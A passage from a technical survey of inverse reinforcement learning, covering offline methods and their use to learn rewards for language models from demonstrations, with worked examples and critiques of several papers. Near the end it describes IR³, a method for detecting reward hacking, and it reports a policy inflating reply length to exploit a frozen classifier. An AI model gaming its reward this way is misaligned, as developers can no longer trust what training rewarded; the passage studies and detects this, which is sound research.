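where P̂ is now the demonstrator's own model of the world and λ says how accurate the analyst takes it to be. (This λ is not the temperature.) In wait-or-go no recorded wait ever ends the episode, and every row of the table fits the behaviour equally well, so any positive λ selects the first row. If the person really had θ = 0.45 and an unfounded fear of losing the prize, the method would still return 2. The prior settles the ambiguity by assuming that people are right about the world.

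A large λ also makes the method cautious without a designed penalty. The mismatch becomes small, leaving the surrogate, which the algorithm now maximises over both the world model and the reward. Because the surrogate subtracts the soft value, maximising it tends to select a world model that agrees with the records but in which the best policy earns little. For drug B, that model would tend to predict death. This steers a policy away from untested actions, but the prediction shouldn't be taken as the doctor's belief.

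Wei and colleagues used a five-by-five grid, where the demonstrator walks to one corner, to illustrate the effect of λ. They expressed the inferred reward as the probability that each square was the target. The corner and its two neighbours together received 0.39 with λ = 0.001, 0.91 with λ = 0.5 and 0.89 with λ = 10. A method that fitted the world model first and then froze it also gave them 0.39. With λ = 0.001, the inferred beliefs wrongly included impossible diagonal moves towards the goal, a form of wishful thinking.

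On D4RL with ten demonstrations, their two algorithms beat the older methods in six of nine settings and did clearly worse than offline ML-IRL in one, Half-Cheetah with medium-replay data. They also bound the gap in performance between the learned policy and the demonstrator. The bound multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ) and the square root of the world-model error by a term of order 1/(1 − γ)², so an accurate world model matters most over long horizons. But it measures policy error by the average of −log π, which isn't zero even for a perfect copy of a random demonstrator. In wait-or-go, that term alone is 1.69. The D4RL experiments don't test whether the method can recover mistaken beliefs, and the paper leaves biased demonstrators to future work.

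Real evidence about beliefs has to come from elsewhere. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first observe people on training tasks with known rewards to infer how each person thinks the environment works. They then use those inferred beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. For example, if someone is soft-optimal and goes 42 per cent of the time for a prize known to be worth 2, they must think that a tenth of waits end the episode. The method requires people to pursue the stated reward during training and to hold the same beliefs in the new task.

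### Doing without a world model

Some methods avoid estimating transition probabilities. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2014) proposes Bayesian methods that estimate preferences and a policy or value function directly. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) replaces the world model with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. It alternates between fitting Q to the current reward and fitting the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

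The conservative term is the log of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, minus the Q of the recorded action, which equals −log π for that action. The likelihood therefore enters through this term, and it covers the actions of everyone in the dataset, not only the demonstrator. Park's convergence proof assumes that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. That can't hold for the algorithm as written if the reward can include a constant. If two candidates differ by 1 everywhere, their Qs differ by 1/(1 − γ), and the reward update turns this back into a difference of exactly 1. In tests with one demonstration, the method beat cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three of four simulated bodies, but Park didn't compare it with offline ML-IRL.

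GLADIUS, which Kang and co-authors introduced in 2025, has a firmer basis. As Kang explains, the likelihood determines the differences between Q values within each state, and an anchor action determines their level through

Q(s, anchor) = r(s, anchor) + γE[V(s′)].

Replacing the expectation with the value of each recorded next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the average squared error that the algorithm minimises. If the anchor action leads to states worth 0 or 6 with equal probability, this adds 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 even when Q is exactly right, and the algorithm can reduce its loss by wrongly moving the two values closer together. GLADIUS trains a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict V(s′) and uses its prediction error to subtract the variance. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), which requires no transition probabilities.

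If the function classes contain the right answer and the networks are well conditioned on the data, the expected squared error of Q over the demonstrator's data shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, apart from optimisation error. The reward is identified only for the state–action pairs those data cover, and only if the anchor's assumed reward is right. Planning a new policy with the reward still requires knowing where the actions lead.

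## From 2024: rewards learned from demonstrations for language models

The problem of an unknown environment does not arise for language models, because an action only adds to the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision problem in which the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. These transitions are deterministic, so anyone can simulate them exactly.

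Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example replies by making each token of the example more probable, given the text before it. The log-probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the sum

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

so fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states. As Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out, this is behavioural cloning.

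The usual argument against cloning is weaker for text than for robots. A cloned driving policy that drifts off the road reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, and practice in the environment can teach it to steer back. A language model can write a correction, but it can't delete a token, so once it departs from the demonstrated text, it never returns to a demonstrated state.

### When learning a reward amounts to copying

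Most work on language models replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β acts as the temperature. The soft-optimal policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around, the reward β log(π/π_ref) makes any policy π soft-optimal, provided that π uses only replies the reference model could produce. If the reward can be any function, a search over rewards is therefore a search over policies, and ML-IRL has the same solution as fine-tuning.

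Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The reference model writes A 20 per cent of the time and the demonstrator 60 per cent. The fitted reward for A exceeds the reward for B by β(log(0.6/0.2) − log(0.4/0.8)) = β log 6 ≈ 1.79β. The resulting policy writes A 60 per cent of the time, as a cloned policy would.

Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the fit, so the fitted rewards can't show whether A is better than a reply to some other prompt. The fit also doesn't determine how a reply's reward is divided among its tokens, because shaping terms can move reward between tokens without changing the fit. The inferred rewards also depend on the reference model. A demonstrator who writes A 20 per cent of the time, just as the reference model does, appears indifferent between the replies. If the reference model instead wrote each reply half the time, the same demonstrator would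 appear to prefer B by 1.39β.

This model also assumes a lot about people. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that it assumes the chooser knows every available option. With Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens.

Any advantage over fine-tuning must come from something other than the likelihood. It could come from restricting the reward to a simpler class of functions, or from using the model's own samples in training.

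### Li and colleagues' two algorithms

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply the bilevel problem to fine-tuning data. The inner problem is the one above, with its penalty for leaving the reference model. As in the robot experiments, the gradient compares demonstrations with the model's own output:

∇L(θ) = (1/β)(E_demo[∇r(x, y; θ)] − E_π[∇r(x, ỹ; θ)]),

where ỹ is a reply that the current policy writes.

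They illustrate the benefit with three replies that the reference model writes equally often, only one of which appears in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of the demonstrated reply to 1. ML-IRL with rewards between 0 and R stops at exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)), which is 0.91 if R = 3β. The limit on the reward causes this difference, not the bilevel structure, since the ML-IRL policy approaches the fine-tuned one as R grows.

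Their explicit algorithm, RFT, trains a separate reward model. It alternates between K updates of the reward and an update of the policy. Their implicit algorithm, IRFT, saves the cost of a second model by substituting β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the reward, which gives

∇L(θ) = E_demo[∇log π_θ(y | x)] − E_π[∇log π_θ(ỹ | x)].

The first term is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. The second is zero, because Σ π∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a linear version of SPIN, an earlier self-play method that Li and colleagues describe as a special case of IRFT. The same argument applies to the formula above, so if the model generates fresh samples for every update, IRFT is ordinary fine-tuning with extra noise.

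In practice IRFT reuses samples from an older version of the model for many updates, and it passes the comparison through a logistic function. The table shows where each variant would end up in the two-reply example, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model:

| Model's own samples | Comparison | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning) | – | 0.6 |
| Fresh at every update | Linear | 0.6 |
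| From the starting model only | Linear | 1 |
| From the starting model only | Logistic | 0.6 |

With old samples and a linear comparison, the objective is 0.4 log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. This keeps rising as p approaches 1, so maximising it pushes the model towards always writing A. The logistic function prevents this and brings p back to the demonstrator's frequency. So the practical algorithm also aims to copy the demonstrator, although it may approach that goal differently and generalise differently from limited data.

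Li and colleagues prove that with T rounds of sampling and K updates per round, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T. Extra updates within a round don't reduce the second term. Their experiments used one round for RFT and between 1 and 16 for IRFT, so the bound is weak for those runs. The proof also divides by the square of the smallest probability that the model gives to any reply. For 100-token replies with Llama 3's vocabulary, this multiplies the constant by at least 10¹⁰²⁰. The guarantee also covers only stationary points, and Li and colleagues say it isn't clear what the policy converges to.

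### What the 2024 experiments found

Li and colleagues tested IRFT on two open models, Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Zephyr with 7 billion, using 50,000 example dialogues. The scores, now of historical interest, are averages over six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics:

| Passes over the data | Rounds of sampling | Pythia | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
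| 2, fine-tuning | – | 37.27 | – |
| 2, SPIN | 1 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2, IRFT | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2, IRFT | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4, SPIN | 2 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4, IRFT | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4, IRFT | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

The paper's main result is that Zephyr's score rose from about 59.5 to 61.03. SPIN reached 61.02 with the same number of passes, and IRFT with 16 rounds did worse than either. On Pythia, the highest and lowest scores differ by only about half a point. Zephyr had already been fine-tuned, and Li and colleagues didn't run more of that fine-tuning for comparison, citing earlier evidence that it would do harm.

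They tested RFT on Pythia with 10,000 replies from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. It earned a higher average score than fine-tuning on the same replies. However, the scores came from the same reward model used to select those 10,000 replies from 160,000, so the demonstrations already reflected its scoring. RFT also trained its reward in a single pass, against samples from the starting model, before training the policy. This procedure is simpler than the algorithm in the theorem and never checks the reward against the improved policy.

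Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn instead. Their version minimises

E_demo[−log π(a | s) + c(log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²].

The first term is the fine-tuning objective, and the bracket is the reward implied by the policy and the value function V, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wulfmeier and colleagues use this constant to represent V.

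The penalty has no effect if V is completely flexible and each prompt has one demonstration, because one can work back from the last token and choose V to make every bracket zero without changing the policy. Any benefit must therefore come from using a single network to compute V and π for every state, so that the penalty restricts both.

The researchers fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. They found that the method improved task scores slightly over ordinary fine-tuning and increased the variety of the output by more. It also resisted overfitting on small datasets. For the smallest T5 model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning, while sampling the model's own text would have added 443. Mixing in such samples made the output more varied but hardly improved the task scores, which suggests that training the model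 on its own text wasn't the main source of the gain.

The models' own samples did help in learning a reward. With 10 per cent of the data coming from the model, the rank correlation between the inferred reward and a standard quality measure was 0.64 for summarisation, 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for mathematics. The quality measures for summaries and translations count overlap with a reference text, so a high correlation shows that the reward is higher for text that resembles the demonstrations, but not that it captures what the writers valued.

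### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues investigated why learning a reward first might help. They mostly studied preference data, in which people compare two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

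The theoretical case against the longer route is strong. A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy's own samples add no such information. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards, and optimisation is perfect, both routes lead to the same policy.

The longer route nevertheless performed better in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both routes. In the longer one, they used a reward model to rank 25 of the policy's own summaries for each prompt, then trained the policy on the best and worst of them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data.

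They attribute this to a difference in complexity. Recognising a good summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks may need less data to learn simple functions. Training a policy on a simple reward then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Rust's bus model has the same advantage over behavioural cloning of Harold Zurcher's decisions.

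If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers tried two-word summaries, which take almost no planning, and the gap fell to about one point. They also tried a reward that counts words shared with a human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out. With this reward, the gap disappeared. A reward model much smaller than the policy also worked about as well as one of the same size, as one would expect if judging is simple.

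All of this evidence comes from comparisons rather than demonstrations. If the explanation also holds for demonstrations, it favours explicit reward models such as RFT's over implicit ones. A reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) is as complicated as the policy, so IRFT would not benefit from judging being simpler than generating.

### Learning the wrong difference

A reward learned from demonstrations also has to separate writing by a person or a stronger model from the learner's own, and the simplest difference between them may have nothing to do with quality. Comparisons largely avoid this problem when both replies come from the same model, because the replies share a style.

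Sun and van der Schaar encountered this problem with demonstrations from GPT-4. A classifier that compared them with a smaller model's output could succeed by recognizing GPT-4's phrasing. They therefore fine-tuned the smaller model on the demonstrations, then trained the classifier to distinguish that model's output before fine-tuning from its output after. They used the reward to select the highest-scoring of many replies sampled from the fine-tuned model.

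GPT-4 compared the selected replies with the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones. On helpfulness, tested with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the selected replies won 93 per cent of comparisons and lost 3 per cent. On harmlessness, tested with GPT-2, they won 68 per cent and lost 18 per cent. The rest were ties. A reward model trained on human comparisons did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so its verdicts may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

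An ideal classifier of this kind computes log(π_tuned/π_start), which is the implicit reward again. The improvement comes from moving the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had already moved it. In the two-reply example, this reward favours A, and keeping the best of four samples raises the frequency of A from 60 to 97 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the demonstrator wrote the B replies by mistake or for good reasons, which can't be determined from the demonstrations.

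*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers more systematic mistakes. Its language-model experiment uses five flawed demonstrators who solve arithmetic problems with different sets of tools. The baseline gives each demonstrator a separate temperature, which can account for more frequent errors but not for consistent neglect of a useful tool.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

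PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), computes the reward from eight numbers describing each reply: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. Using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, a logistic classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's replies. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that a reply is a demonstration. The reward function has only 44 coefficients and a constant, so a person can read all of it.

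GPT-5.1 wrote most of the demonstrations, in separate versions for adults and children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second set for general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the same model before training, according to Gemini 2.5 Flash and leaving out ties:

| Training | Qwen 3B, 500 demonstrations | Qwen 3B, 4,000 | Gemma 4B, 4,000 | Qwen 3B, UltraFeedback, 4,000 |
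|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9 | 79.0 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| PARED | 64.6 | 72.1 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5 | 85.8 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then the two quality scores | – | 73.8 | 75.9 | – |

For Qwen on the adult and child prompts, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations and worse with 4,000. This fits the idea that a simple reward class helps most when data are scarce, although the 95 per cent intervals for 500 demonstrations overlap slightly. Using PARED after fine-tuning improved on fine-tuning alone in every column.

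Not all of this can be credited to the demonstrations, because two of the features are already judgments of quality by a 27-billion-parameter model. The last row shows a policy trained directly on the average of those two scores, with no inferred reward. It did worse than PARED for Qwen but much better for Gemma. Wiliński and colleagues also warn that a single language model judged the results and may favour certain styles or lengths.

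When the researchers trained the classifier once and then froze it, the fine-tuned Qwen policy's replies grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier came to rate the policy's replies as more expert than the demonstrations. Its readable coefficients helped to explain this failure, because those on length were positive and longer replies could therefore earn more reward. Retraining the classifier during policy training kept replies near 648 tokens and gave a win rate of 85.8 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for the frozen classifier.

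The drawback of this repair is that a classifier that changes with the policy describes how the demonstrator currently differs from that policy, as GAIL's discriminator does, rather than a fixed set of preferences. The coefficients can also be misread. The demonstrations were shorter on average than the policy's early replies, so a positive weight on length can't simply mean that the experts wrote more. It can be interpreted only together with the squared and product terms.

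### When the demonstrations leave out the reasoning

Fine-tuning can copy only what the demonstrations contain, and many datasets contain final answers without the reasoning that produced them. Computing the likelihood of an answer then requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a language model as a judge that receives only the question and the answer. The judge estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The policy generates its own reasoning, and this probability is its only reward. The researchers expected crude differences such as length to become useless to the judge once the policy's answers matched the reference answers in those respects, which would force it to rely on deeper differences.

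On four-digit multiplication, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched training with an exact checker. On a programming task that requires writing an arithmetic expression to reach a target, fine-tuning on the answers scored about 45 per cent. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge surpassed training with the checker after 4,000 steps, although the researchers gave their method more training steps than they gave the checker.

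These tasks leave little room for style, so a judge can't succeed for long without learning something about correctness. The researchers also generated abstracts for grant proposals, and human scientists found them harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. In open-ended writing like this, a reply can pass for a demonstration without being good.

### Adding preference labels

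Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), a 2024 method from some members of Li and colleagues' group, fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons, alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy. A comparison contributes the log-probability of the labeller's choice, log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A demonstration contributes log π(y | x), as before.

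Demonstrations and comparisons measure reward in different units. In the two-reply example, the demonstrations imply that A is better by 1.79β. If labellers choose A over B three times in four, the comparisons imply a difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The two agree if β is about 0.61. If the analyst has fixed β at 0.1, the demonstrations imply a difference of only 0.18, and the fitted difference has to be a compromise between 0.18 and 1.10. Comparisons could therefore help to estimate β, but only if labellers and writers want the same things and the reference model describes reasonably well how people write by default.

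### Inferring the reward of a trained model

The demonstrator can also be a language model. After RLHF, its developers may want to know what the training actually rewarded, and an outsider may have only the model's replies as evidence. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to probe such models.

Inferring the reward used to tune a language model is easier than inferring a person's reward, since the analyst knows roughly how training produced the behaviour. It also allows a direct test. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a reward model to recognise toxic comments, uses it to tune a language model, then infers a reward from the tuned model and compares it with the original. Experiments on human writing have no original reward to compare against.

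*IR³* (2026) aims to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. It mixes one reply from the tuned model with K replies from the model before tuning, and trains a reward model to pick out the tuned one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that reply j is the tuned one is

(π_tuned(yⱼ)/π_start(yⱼ)) / Σᵢ (π_tuned(yᵢ)/π_start(yᵢ)).

If the tuned model is soft-optimal, each ratio equals exp(r/β) divided by the same Z(x). Z(x) cancels, leaving a softmax of the rewards, so the method doesn't need to add up the probabilities of all possible replies. It recovers r/β up to a constant for each prompt.

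The result depends on how far the training went. Suppose the true reward favours A by 1.79, with β = 1, and the starting model writes A 20 per cent of the time. Full training would raise this to 60 per cent. If the developers stop at 40 per cent, the inferred difference is log(0.4/0.2) − log(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.98, just over half the true difference. An analyst who assumes training had finished would underestimate how strongly the reward favours A, and more samples from the model wouldn't correct the error.
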